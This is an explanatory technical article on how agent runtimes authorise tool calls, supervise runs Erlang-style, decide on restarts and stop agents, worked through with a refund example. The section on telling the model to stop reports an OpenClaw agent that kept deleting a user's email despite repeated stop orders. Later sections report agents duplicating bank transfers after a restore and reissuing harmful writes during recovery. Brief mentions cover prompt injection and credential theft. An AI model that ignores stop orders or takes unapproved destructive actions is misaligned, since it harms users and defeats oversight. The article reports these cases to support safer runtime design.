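# Supervised AI agent runs: tool authorisation, deadlines and tool calls whose effects are unknown

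## What is an agent run, and what does its runtime control?

An AI agent is a language model and a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text, so it can write "I have refunded your order" when no refund has been made. To make the refund, the program must find a refund request in the model's output and send it to a payment service. Engineers call this program the agent's runtime, or harness. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first request to a final status.

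Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define the harness as everything in an agent except the model. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all built for writing software. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool, has roughly 100 lines of Python, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the code in the large harnesses is for safety, user interfaces and extensibility rather than for solving the task. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), even the smallest harness must have a loop that alternates reasoning with action, an interface to tools, some management of the text the model sees, and controls such as limits and checks. Mini-SWE-Agent's controls are caps on cost and steps, plus a few recent additions such as a time limit.

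### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to refund a customer 40 dollars of a 100-dollar order and then email her a confirmation. The shop's developers have provided three tools. `create_refund` sends a refund request to the payment service, `list_refunds` looks up the refunds on an order, and `send_email` sends a message. A tool here is a piece of functionality that developers describe to the model, with a name, an explanation and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide to function calling includes issuing a refund as one of its examples.

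The runtime begins by sending the model the task and the descriptions of the tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. In JSON, the usual notation, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "create_refund",
  "input": { "charge": "ch_812", "amount": 4000 }
}
```

(The amount is 4000 because the payment interface in this example, which follows Stripe's *Create a refund*, takes the smallest unit of the currency, here cents.)

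At this point the customer's money has not moved. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one symbol for what the model proposes and another for the action that the harness executes. One reply from the model may lead to several actions, or to none.

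What the runtime does next falls into four steps, and it can stop the call at either of the first two.

The runtime checks each tool call's arguments against the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. A call that lacks a required argument, such as a charge number, fails the check. The runtime can then return an error message in place of a result, and according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a Claude model will usually try again two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls fit the schema from the start. Neither measure catches a wrong value of the right type, such as 40000 instead of 4000. If the model hits its length limit in the middle of a call, software that repairs the broken JSON can produce arguments that pass the check but are incomplete, such as an email body missing its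 second half. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, a deliberately small coding agent, does not execute any tool call from a message cut off in this way.

Next the runtime allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves it. Developers can implement this decision in an authorisation hook, a function that the runtime calls before executing each tool call.

The runtime then executes the call, using a secret key that the payment service requires and the model does not have. Anthropic's advice on secure deployment is to keep such credentials outside the agent's environment and have a proxy (an intermediate server) add the key to each outgoing request. The company learned this partly from its own hosted agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran code written by the model in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading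 the model to read its own environment. In the later design, the keys are stored in a vault and a proxy fetches them for each call, so even the loop that drives the model never receives them.

Finally, the runtime adds the payment service's answer to the conversation, tagged with the call's identifier, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model may now output a call to `send_email`, in which case the same four steps follow. The loop ends when the model outputs plain text with no tool call.

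*ClawGym II* (2026) treats the harness as a mathematical function. It takes the current state of the workspace, the context that the harness maintains and the model's requested action, and returns an updated workspace, an updated context and an observation for the model. The harness controls everything between the action and the observation, which makes it the natural place to limit a run. It can refuse an action whatever the model outputs, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The model also depends on the runtime for information, since all it receives about the refund is what the runtime writes into the observation. In Anthropic's hosted service, for instance, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string, and if the container behind a tool dies, the model gets an error message in that string.

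This control has gaps. Some tools run on the model provider's side. When a Claude model searches the web, for example, Anthropic's servers run the search and usually return a finished answer. The developer can switch the tool on or off but usually can't approve or refuse each search. Tools that run shell commands leave another gap, because one approved command can do anything its environment permits. The shop's runtime has more control over refunds because `create_refund` does only one thing, and the runtime can read the amount from the arguments before the money is sent.

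### Reads and effects

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the runtime, such as issuing a refund with `create_refund` or sending a message with `send_email`. `list_refunds` only reads data, so calling it twice returns the same list and does no harm. A runtime therefore has good reason to treat calls that can have effects differently from calls that only read.

The runtime first needs to know what each tool can do. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, gives developers four labels for describing a tool. They cover whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. By default, an unlabelled tool is treated as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside parties. The labels are only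 hints, because a dishonest developer can mark a tool read-only even though it deletes files. Under the standard, runtimes must therefore not rely on labels unless they come from a trusted source. The shop wrote its own three tools, so it already knows what they do.

Effects also differ in how far anyone can undo them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are only partly reassuring, because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is generally easy to revert, and the sample dates from late 2025 and early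 2026, when agents were little used in customer service or finance. Even 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls. The share is much higher in the refund task, because one of the two things the agent has to do is send an email.

Repeating a refund can pay the customer twice, because Stripe lets a merchant make partial refunds until the whole charge has been refunded. On a 100-dollar charge, a second 40-dollar refund succeeds and the customer gets 80 dollars back, whereas on a 40-dollar charge it would raise an error. Stripe cannot determine from the amounts alone whether the shop intended the second refund.

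### From created to done

A run that takes many turns needs a status that other programs can look up. *Run Lifecycle and Phases*, from awakenworks, describes a runtime with four statuses. A run is *created* when the runtime has stored it but not started it, *running* while it executes, *waiting* while it depends on a decision from outside, and *done* when it is over. A waiting run can return to running, but a done run cannot change status.

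The refund might pass through these states as follows. The runtime stores the task (created) and asks the model for a first step (running). The model requests `create_refund`. Before every tool call, this runtime goes through a phase named ToolGate, which only decides whether the call may proceed. The shop requires a manager to approve all refunds, so the runtime suspends the call and saves its state (waiting). An hour later the manager approves, the runtime replays the call, and the refund goes through. The model then asks for the email, the runtime sends it, and the model closes with a sentence of plain text (done). If the model had requested a harmless lookup in the same reply as the refund, the lookup could have gone ahead in the meantime. The run counts as waiting only when no call is executing and at least one is still suspended.

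When a run ends or pauses, the runtime records one of seven reasons:

| Reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| NaturalEnd | The model replied without a tool call |
| BehaviorRequested | A plug-in asked the runtime to skip the model |
| Stopped | A limit set in advance took effect |
| Cancelled | A cancellation signal arrived from outside |
| Blocked | The permission check blocked the run |
| Suspended | A tool call needs an outside decision |
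| Error | Something failed |

"Suspended" leaves the run waiting, and the other six end it. A run can be "Stopped" by a limit on the number of rounds, the elapsed time, the tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), or the tool errors in a row. A developer can also have the run stop when the model calls a particular tool, writes text that matches a pattern, or keeps repeating an identical call. This runtime checks all of these conditions at the end of a round, so a 60-second limit will not, on its own, interrupt a refund request that hangs for five minutes.

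Some runtimes distinguish fewer outcomes. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has three: ok, error and timeout. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a run times out after 48 hours by default, and the runtime aborts it. But a program waiting for the result stops waiting after 30 seconds by default and also gets the status "timeout", while the run continues. A developer who thought this status meant the run had ended and started a second one could have two agents working on the same refund.

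None of these reasons shows whether the agent did its job. NaturalEnd means that the model stopped issuing tool calls, which may happen after the refund but before the email. Zhang and colleagues scored 52,168 recorded attempts at benchmark tasks separately on whether the run ended normally with a usable result and whether it solved the task. Some runs ended normally without solving the task, and others earned credit despite ending abnormally. Similarly, if the manager cancels the run just after the refund, the runtime records it as Cancelled even though the 40 dollars have been paid out. The run's status doesn't show the state of the customer's account, so someone has to check that with the payment service.

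### Three ways the refund can go wrong

A run may not stop on its own. The agent could look up its refund, find it pending and look again hundreds of times, with the shop paying for every round. The runtime determines whether anything stops this loop. Barbaste and colleagues found a default limit of 100 turns in Google's Gemini CLI and 90 iterations in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. OpenCode has no step limit unless the user sets one. Pi omits a limit on principle, so its loop continues for as long as the model keeps calling tools. A separate process called a supervisor can start such a run, watch it and decide what happens when it ends.

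The agent may also make a call it should not. The model may refund 400 dollars, pick the wrong customer, or obey an instruction planted in a complaint email, an attack called prompt injection. These calls can all be well formed, so they pass the check on their arguments. Giving the model fewer arguments to fill in prevents some of them. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for arguments their code already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no arguments because the program supplies the order number. The shop's code could set the refund amount in the same way. The runtime must still allow or deny the calls the model makes.

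The last possibility is that a call ends without a reply, for example because the connection drops after the runtime sends the refund request. The final states that awakenworks defines for a tool call are succeeded, failed and cancelled. None of them fits here, because a write that times out may already have taken effect (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*). If the runtime records the call as failed and the model tries again, a second refund could go through, because the 100-dollar charge is large enough to cover both.

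## What does it mean to supervise a run as a process?

A runtime supervises a run by executing it in a separate process while another process, the supervisor, waits for notice of how the run ends. A process is a running piece of a program with its own memory. The idea is much older than AI agents. Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone exchanges, which handle tens of thousands of calls at once and must keep working for years, so a fault in one call must not end the others. Erlang's standard set of libraries, OTP, includes a ready-made supervisor, and several agent libraries now build on it. Likewise, if one customer's run crashes at the shop, the other refunds should continue, and some program has to detect that the crashed run did not finish.

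### Processes that share nothing

Joe Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's creators, explained the design in his doctoral thesis. Nobody knows how to remove every error from a large program, so he proposed dividing the program into isolated processes and providing ways to monitor and restart them. If two processes share memory, both can fail when one corrupts it. Erlang's processes therefore share nothing and interact only by sending messages that contain copies of data.

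The sender of a message continues without waiting, so a receiver that hangs cannot block it. But the sender does not know whether the message arrived, which Armstrong called "send and pray". It can be sure only if the receiver sends back a confirmation. The shop's runtime has the same problem when it sends a refund request over the internet.

Erlang provides these processes itself instead of relying on the operating system, and they use few enough resources that a program can create one for every independent activity. In an agent runtime, it is natural to create one per run. Armstrong also advised programmers not to write code for situations they had not foreseen. A worker process that meets such a situation should crash, and a different process should handle the recovery. "Let it crash" became the Erlang community's best-known slogan. This approach keeps recovery code out of the worker,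 and it still works when a whole computer fails, because the recovery process can run on another computer.

### Links and monitors

Erlang has two ways to notify one process that another has ended. One is the link, which *Processes*, a chapter of the Erlang/OTP reference manual, describes as a two-way connection. When either process ends, the other receives an exit signal with the reason. If the reason is `normal`, because the process had no more code to execute, the signal has no effect by default. Any other reason terminates the receiver too, unless it is set to receive exit signals as ordinary messages. Supervisors are set up this way, so they keep running when the processes they supervise end.

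A monitor works in one direction. The watching process gets a `'DOWN'` message when the watched process ends, but the watched process is unaffected if the watcher ends first. If the watched process no longer exists when the monitor is set up, the message arrives immediately, so the watcher is not left waiting. According to O'Reilly's *Monitors*, an excerpt from *Programming Erlang*, servers typically use monitors to keep track of their clients.

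In the shop, the supervisor would link to the refund run, and the process behind the web page would only monitor it. If the employee who requested the refund closes the browser, the page's process ends but the run continues.

### What happens when a run's process dies

Suppose `create_refund` succeeds, and the run then crashes because the code that prepares the email finds no name in the customer's record.

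1. No code handles the error, so the process terminates. Its exit reason contains the error and the place in the program where it occurred.
2. Erlang releases the resources that the language gave to the process, such as its registered name and its in-memory tables.
3. Erlang then sends an exit signal to the supervisor and a `'DOWN'` message to every process that monitors the run. Because the release comes first, a replacement can take over the old name without a clash.
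4. The supervisor applies its restart rule, which may be to do nothing.
5. The caller, meaning the program that asked for the run, gets the `'DOWN'` message instead of a result and can report a failure.

The customer still has her 40 dollars but has received no email. The refund is a record in the payment service's database, so Erlang has nothing to release there, and the exit reason refers only to the missing name.

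An exit signal does not always mean that the work has stopped. Erlang programs can call native code, typically written in C, and Erlang/OTP cannot force some long-running native code to stop when the process that called it dies. If a run and a process linked to it are on different computers and the network connection between them is lost, the linked process receives an exit signal with the reason `noconnection`, although the run may still be alive. Starting a replacement then carries the same risk as misreading OpenClaw's "timeout" status.

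### Supervision trees and the restart limit

Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* calls the processes under a supervisor its children. They can be workers or other supervisors, so a large program forms a tree. Each child has a restart type. A supervisor always restarts a *permanent* child, restarts a *transient* child only if it ended abnormally, and never restarts a *temporary* child. The *Supervisor behaviour* page for Elixir, a newer language that runs on Erlang's virtual machine, adds that a supervisor counts any ending of a temporary child as a success, even a crash.

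The default is permanent, which suits a server that should always be available. It would be a serious mistake for the refund, because a permanent run that issued the refund, sent the email and ended normally would start again from the beginning.

The supervisor also has a strategy, which determines whether other children restart along with the one that failed. *NVLang* (2025), which presents a typed language for the same virtual machine, defines the strategies as sets. If the children in starting order are c₁ to cₙ and cᵢ fails, the supervisor restarts the following:

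| Strategy | Children restarted | Possible use in an agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| one_for_one | cᵢ only | Runs for different customers |
| rest_for_one | cᵢ and every child started after it | A connection to a tool server, then the agents that use it |
| one_for_all | c₁ to cₙ | Agents that work on one shared plan |

A process that crashes for the same reason every time would restart forever, so OTP limits the number of restarts in a period, by default to one in five seconds. If a supervisor exceeds its limit, it terminates all its children and then itself, and the supervisor above it has to deal with the failure. The limits of nested supervisors multiply. In Erlang/OTP's example, two levels that each allow 10 restarts let a crashing process restart 100 times. Restarting a telephone process uses almost no resources, but an agent that starts over sends the model its task again, and the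 shop pays for each attempt.

The limit can also stop runs that are working properly. Suppose the shop puts its refund runs under the same supervisor as runs that only look up orders, and lets OTP restart the lookups. Two lookup crashes within five seconds would exceed the default limit, and the supervisor would terminate every refund in progress. Putting the two kinds of run under separate supervisors avoids this.

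A supervisor can also become a bottleneck. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026) notes that OTP's supervisor is synchronous and single-threaded. While it stops one child, it handles no other requests, and by default it waits up to five seconds for a worker to finish. If all runs start through one supervisor, a customer's new run may have to wait for an old one to shut down.

### One process per run in BeamAgent

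BeamAgent, an agent library for Elixir, applies this model almost directly. A dynamic supervisor, which adds child processes on request, starts each run as a GenServer, OTP's standard server process. If a tool raises an error and crashes its run, the other runs are unaffected.

The program that requests a run waits for a result. It receives `{:ok, run}` only if the run finished and then passed a check. In every other case, including a crash, it receives `{:error, run}` with the reason and a trace of the steps so far. In the refund example, the trace could show the shop that the agent had called `create_refund` before the crash. The check can require calls to certain tools, so the shop could catch a model that reports sending an email it never sent. Requiring a call to `create_refund` would not catch a refund of 400 dollars.

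All runs in BeamAgent are temporary. The library treats a crashed run as a final result and returns it to the caller, so its supervisor never restarts the run. The supervisor cleans up and contains the failure. BeamAgent can also forcibly terminate a run that greatly exceeds its time limit.

### Permits that return when a run ends

A shop that starts a process for every request can still overload its model provider or its own servers. Erlang ADK, another agent library, limits how many runs are active at once. Its guide *Runtime safety and admission control* describes a controller that issues permits. A run must get a permit before it does any work with the model. The guide's example configuration allows 256 permits in total and 16 for each agent, with exceptions such as 4 for a batch agent and 32 for an interactive one. ("Agent" here means a named kind of agent, which may have many runs.)

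When no permit is free, the controller either refuses the request immediately or puts it in a queue of limited length. In the example, the queue holds 1,024 requests, and each waits up to 30 seconds. The controller serves the oldest request whose agent is below its own limit, so a backlog of batch work does not delay interactive requests.

Each permit belongs to a process, which the controller monitors. If the run crashes, the controller gets a `'DOWN'` message and takes the permit back. Without the monitor, every crash that skipped the cleanup code would lose one permit, and after 256 such crashes the runtime would accept no more work. The controller uses the same procedure whether the run releases its permit, crashes, reaches its deadline or is cancelled, so it returns each permit only once.

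Languages without Erlang's processes need another way to tie a permit to its user. In Rust, adk_core's *ConcurrencyPermit* holds at most one global slot and one slot for a particular tool, and releases them when the program discards the permit object. In both designs, a returned permit means only that the local work has ended, so the payment service may still be processing the refund.

### Web handlers, operating-system processes and containers

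The simplest way to build the refund agent is to put its loop in the code that answers a web request, which is adequate for a run of a few seconds. A longer run depends on a connection that a browser, a proxy or a new release of the website can close at any time. In many web servers, the loop also shares memory with other requests, so one run that uses too much can bring down the rest. Erlang ADK's guide advises developers using Phoenix, a web framework for Elixir, to start the run separately and let the page follow it by its identifier. The process that handles the request should neither own the run nor link to it.

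| Where the loop runs | What it isolates | What the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Web request handler | Often only errors that the web framework catches | Usually memory, and the lifetime of the request |
| Erlang process | Memory and crashes | The virtual machine, its files, credentials and processor time |
| Operating-system process | Memory and crashes, including those of native code | The computer's resources and, by default, the user's files |
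| Container | Also files and, if configured, network access and resource use | The operating system's kernel |

Armstrong acknowledged that isolation between processes is only approximate, because one process can still slow down the others by using too much memory or processor time. Erlang's isolation also protects against mistakes rather than attacks, since code in any Erlang process can generally read the files and keys available to the whole virtual machine. An agent that runs shell commands or model-written code therefore needs a container or something stronger. The shop's agent has only three fixed tools, so an Erlang process is enough to keep one crash from spreading. A runtime can also use an Erlang process to supervise each run and a container to execute its code.

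None of these arrangements isolates the payment service. Two runs that refund the same order will give the customer two refunds, even if each run has its own container.

### Does restarting work for agents?

Restarting fixes many ordinary faults because the new process begins in a known state and the cause, such as a brief network failure, has often gone away. Pan, in *Your Agent Needs a Supervisor, Not a Retry Loop*, gives a further reason to restart agents: when an agent retries within the same conversation, its failed attempts and error messages stay in its context and degrade what it does next. A restart clears them. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a proposal for organisations staffed by agents, makes the same argument and adds that the restart limit can serve as a rule for calling in a human. After, say, three failures, the supervisor passes the task and the evidence to a human.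 Neither work tests these design arguments by experiment.

A clean restart is riskier when the agent has already changed something outside its own process. If the original task was to refund 40 dollars, for example, the new run starts with that same task and may have no record that the old run already issued the refund. An ordinary program repeats the same request, which a well-designed service can recognise as a duplicate, but a language model may write a different request that the service doesn't recognise.

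Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. The agent then crashed, and the software restored it to a point just before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent made the transfer again under a new reference number, and the bank paid twice. In 10 trials without a restore, it made no duplicate transfers. The experiment was small and used one model, but Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of related problems from 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

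Agents repeat effects even when their process survives. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recordings of agents that wrote Python code to operate simulated apps. They found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after making at least one call that writes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again. Some repeats are harmless, so they also checked a sample against the apps' databases. Where this check confirmed that a block had taken partial effect, an estimated 24.6% of recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated an effect, and the others deleted data or made a new wrong change. The recordings are mostly of older models, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from a shopping app, so the rate may not hold for current agents elsewhere. However, an agent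 restarted from nothing would know less than these agents, which could see the error message and their own earlier code.

A supervisor would have detected none of those failures, because no process died. This is a general limit of the analogy with telephone software. OTP acts when a process ends, but a model that refunds the wrong customer raises no exception, and its run ends normally. The design notes in agenKic-orKistrator's *Decision #4* add that a silent hang is undetectable without a heartbeat, a regular signal that the agent is still working. Runtimes need checks besides supervision for both problems.

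### Which runs should restart?

Agent libraries differ on this. In Jido's *agents that self heal*, the OTP supervisor restarts a crashed agent automatically. Jido computes an agent's next state separately from carrying out its actions, so a crash between the two leaves the agent's own state consistent, but it cannot do the same for a payment that has already gone out. pig, a library for the language Gleam, can reload an agent's stored conversation after each restart. ExAgent, written in Elixir, can save a snapshot after every completed run. If it crashed between the refund and the email, it would restart with no record of the refund, because the run had not completed. These designs suit long-lived assistants that must remain available between requests better than a single task that moves money.

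Temporary is the safer restart type for runs with effects. Its drawback is that the customer in the example gets no email until a person or another program picks up the failed run. But that program can first call `list_refunds` and then send only the email, while a supervisor with a fixed restart rule cannot determine that only the email remains to be sent. Erlang ADK's agent evaluation service follows a similar policy. After a crash, it marks stored jobs that were queued or running as failed and does not replay them.

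Transient is a good choice, however, for runs that only read. Suppose an employee asks an agent which refunds from last week are still pending, and the run crashes halfway. Restarting it uses some more tokens and may change the wording of the answer, but no customer is paid twice. Asking the employee to resubmit the question would inconvenience them for no benefit. The runtime should give such a run only tools that read, because the restarted model may choose different steps and make changes even if the first attempt made none.

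A supervisor also has to decide how long to wait before a restart, and whether to restart at all. With OTP's default limit, it would stop restarting an agent within seconds if the model provider were down. *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run code written by a model, waits longer after each successive crash, up to an hour, on the grounds that outages usually end. If an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the agent. ByteChef's *Crash Recovery* rules out automatically resuming runs that exceeded their time limit, because they would immediately exceed it again.

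Many runs begin by reading and have effects only later. The refund agent might look up the order before it pays anything, and a crash during the lookup is harmless. Ellipsis' *How a run executes* describes a hosted service that restarts a run from scratch if an infrastructure failure interrupts it before the agent has acted. OTP cannot switch a child from transient to temporary during a run, so a runtime built on it would have to make every such run temporary. The caller could then start a new run if the trace shows no call that could have had an effect. This works only if the runtime saves each call in the trace before sending it. Otherwise, a crash just after the refund request would leave the request out of the trace, and the run would look safe to repeat.

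## How can the runtime stop a run?

Sometimes a person has to end a run before the model has finished, for example when a shop employee notices that the refund agent has picked the wrong customer. The employee can send the model a message telling it to stop, which works only if the model obeys. The runtime can request cancellation, which works only if its code reaches a point where it checks for the request. The supervisor or the operating system can kill the process that executes the run, but only if someone can reach that process. None of these methods undoes a refund request that the payment service has already accepted.

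### Telling the model to stop

A chat message is the least reliable of these methods because the model receives it as just more text. The message stops the run only if the runtime delivers it and the model then stops requesting tool calls.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that her OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Fortune covered the incident in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the runtime shortens the older part of a conversation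 to make room, and that her instruction to wait was lost.

The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on. Yue's screenshots show that the agent kept running commands while she sent three orders about a minute apart: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

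OpenClaw's code suggests why her messages failed. The program already had a stop command that did not depend on the model. A user could send `/stop`, or a message consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", and the runtime would abort the run. None of Yue's three messages exactly matched any of these. If her copy used this code, the runtime treated them as ordinary conversation, though "stop" alone would have worked. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* soon added many more phrases, including "stop openclaw". By release 2026.2.24, the list covered all three of her messages.

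Other messages still go to the model. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, a message sent during a run reaches the model at the next "model boundary", when the runtime calls the model again. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots contained the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a loop, a single tool call could have removed many emails before the model received anything new.

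It is unclear how much email Yue lost. A speaker at a technology conference said that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a reply from the agent that mentions hundreds of emails trashed or archived. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence, and the press reports are all based on Yue's posts.

Matching whole messages prevents an instruction about a task, such as "stop sending me the weekly summary", from ending the run. But a person in a hurry will not remember a list of phrases. A stop button, like the one in OpenClaw's web interface, is better because it has only one meaning.

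### Cancellation that the code checks for

Cancellation is a request that the running code must check for and act on. Programmers usually implement it with a cancellation token, an object shared by several parts of a program. One part marks the token as cancelled, and the others check it at suitable points. How quickly the run stops therefore depends on where the programmer put those checks.

The Rust library serdes_ai_agent checks for cancellation at the start of each step, which is one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow. When it runs tool calls one after another, it also checks before each call. Suppose the employee cancels while the model is still writing its request for the refund. When the model's reply arrives, the library finds that the token is cancelled and marks the refund call as cancelled without sending it.

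The library can also execute the tool calls from one reply in parallel, but the parallel code in serdes_ai_agent's *run.rs* does not check the cancellation token. With this setting, the same cancellation would not prevent the refund. The runtime would send it, wait for the result and stop only at the start of the next step. Neither the sequential nor the parallel code checks the token between retries, so a cancelled run can send a call again if the tool returns an error that the library classifies as temporary.

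Nous, an agent library for Elixir, can check for cancellation more often. When a provider streams a model's reply in small chunks, Nous checks between chunks. If the employee cancels halfway through the reply, Nous abandons it before executing any tool calls it contains.

More frequent checks do not help if the code is blocked. After sending the refund request, the runtime may have to wait for the reply before it can reach its next check. If the payment service takes five minutes to reply, the cancellation also takes five minutes. With the Model Context Protocol toolkit for C#, a tool should pass its cancellation token to whatever operation it is waiting for, so that the wait ends promptly. The runtime can then shut down, although the payment service still has the request.

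### Why Temporal activities send heartbeats

Stopping work is harder when it runs on a different computer from the program that is trying to stop it. Temporal, a service that many companies use for long-running jobs, divides a job into a workflow, which determines what happens next, and activities, which do the work. The refund would be an activity and would run on a computer called a worker.

Workers contact the Temporal service to ask for work. A running activity can send heartbeats to the service, which includes any cancellation in its reply. Temporal's *Activity Execution* therefore warns that an activity must send heartbeats to receive cancellations. An activity that sends one request and waits for the answer without sending heartbeats would finish without receiving the cancellation.

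Even an activity that receives the cancellation may ignore it. This can be the right choice, for instance if it has issued the refund but still has to save the refund's number. But Temporal delivers only one cancellation request to an activity, so requesting cancellation again will not stop an activity that ignored the first request.

The workflow can either wait until the activity accepts the cancellation or continue without waiting. Waiting is better for the refund, because a workflow that continues could notify the employee that the run has ended while the activity is still sending money.

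### Killing the process

Killing the process needs no cooperation from the model or the agent's code. On Linux and macOS, a program can catch the termination signal SIGTERM and clean up before it exits, but it cannot catch SIGKILL, which the operating system uses to end it directly. Killing is therefore the best way to stop code that is stuck or does not respond to cancellation.

Someone must still be able to reach the process. Yue could do so only from the computer itself. A business that runs agents overnight needs a way to kill them remotely, which should not go through the agent.

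Killing the process also prevents it from cleaning up. It may leave a half-written file, and it loses anything it held only in memory, including which tool calls were waiting for a reply. The list of calls in progress should therefore be stored outside the process.

Finally, the process may have started others. On Linux and macOS, a child process does not automatically exit when its parent does, so a shell command that deletes files in a loop can continue after the agent that started it has exited. A runtime can avoid this by running the agent and everything it starts in one container and stopping the whole container. OpenClaw's advice for background processes is weaker. It tells users to ask the agent to kill them, which fails if the agent has stopped following instructions.

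### An orderly stop

An orderly stop begins with cancellation and uses killing only for what remains. For the refund agent, the runtime could proceed as follows:

1. It refuses all new tool calls from the run. Its authorisation hook can deny them whatever the model outputs.
2. It requests cancellation of the run, its sub-agents and its calls in progress.
3. It waits for a fixed grace period, in which replies can arrive and code can clean up.
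4. It kills the run's process if that process is still alive.
5. It kills any child processes and sub-agents that are left.
6. It records which calls were still in flight, meaning sent but not yet answered.

The runtime has to refuse new calls first. Otherwise, the model could request another refund during the grace period, or start a new sub-agent after the runtime had listed the ones to stop. Queued messages can also restart the agent once the current run ends. OpenClaw's `/stop` aborts the run and clears the conversation's queued messages.

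The length of the grace period depends on what is in progress. If the payment service usually answers within two seconds, killing the run after one second saves almost no time and leaves the shop unsure whether it paid the customer. But if a shell command is deleting an inbox, waiting only lets it delete more emails. A runtime could therefore set a separate grace period for each tool, with little or none for commands that make many changes.

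The period also needs a fixed end, because a process that kept reporting a little progress could otherwise extend it indefinitely. When OpenClaw uses OpenAI's Codex to run an agent, it allows two minutes for local work to settle after Codex reports that its turn is over. After an abort and its cleanup, it allows a further five seconds for queued updates. According to OpenClaw, progress does not extend either limit, and both apply even to runs with no overall time limit.

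If a run does not stop in time, the runtime should report that. Since February 2026, OpenClaw has aborted the active run before resetting a conversation. If the run has not stopped, OpenClaw returns "unavailable" instead of starting afresh while the old run is still working.

However, the status on the screen can show a run as finished before the work is done. OpenClaw marks an aborted chat as finished immediately and continues the cleanup in the background. To protect its own records during the cleanup, it gives each run a claim on the conversation's transcript, and a run that loses its claim to a newer one can no longer write there. The shop's payment service doesn't check these claims, so it will accept a refund from either run.

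### Stopping sub-agents

A sub-agent is a run that another run starts to do part of its task. Suppose the refund agent sends the refund itself and has a sub-agent email the customer. If the employee stops only the refund agent before it sends the refund, the sub-agent may still tell the customer that her money is on its way.

The runtime must therefore know which runs belong together. In Erlang, links between processes can spread an exit from a parent to its children. OpenClaw's `/stop` stops the sub-agents that the current run started, and its reply gives the number stopped. An employee who expected three sub-agents to stop and sees two knows that something may still be running. In Temporal, cancelling a workflow often cancels its activities too, but developers can prevent the cancellation from spreading.

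Tools can also start further work. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool may pause to request text from a model or an answer from the user. The agent's runtime, which is the client here, may cancel the tool call during that pause. According to the protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby, the Ruby toolkit then cancels the tool's request automatically if the connection uses HTTP. If the connection uses the standard input and output of a local process, the toolkit's only thread is occupied waiting for that request, so the request runs to completion and the tool can notice the cancellation only afterwards.

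### What an MCP cancellation does not promise

Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. If the shop's refund tool is on such a server, the runtime has to ask the server to cancel the call. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) defines how. For a server that runs as a local process, the runtime sends a notice like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
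  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "123",
    "reason": "Employee stopped the run"
  }
}
```

Over HTTP, the runtime cancels a request by closing its response stream, and the server must treat the closure as a cancellation. A broken connection therefore has the same effect as a deliberate stop. If the office network fails before the response arrives, the server may abandon a refund that the employee wanted.

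The standard recommends that the server stop processing the request, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the notice if the request is unknown, already complete or impossible to cancel. The standard describes the notice as "fire and forget", meaning that the runtime gets no confirmation that the server received it or acted on it.

Following the rules can also lose information that the shop would want, such as the refund's number. The server should not answer a cancelled request, and the runtime should ignore any answer that arrives anyway. This loses nothing if the call only reads data, but if the call moves money, there is good reason for the runtime to log a late answer despite the recommendation, even if it does not pass the answer to the model.

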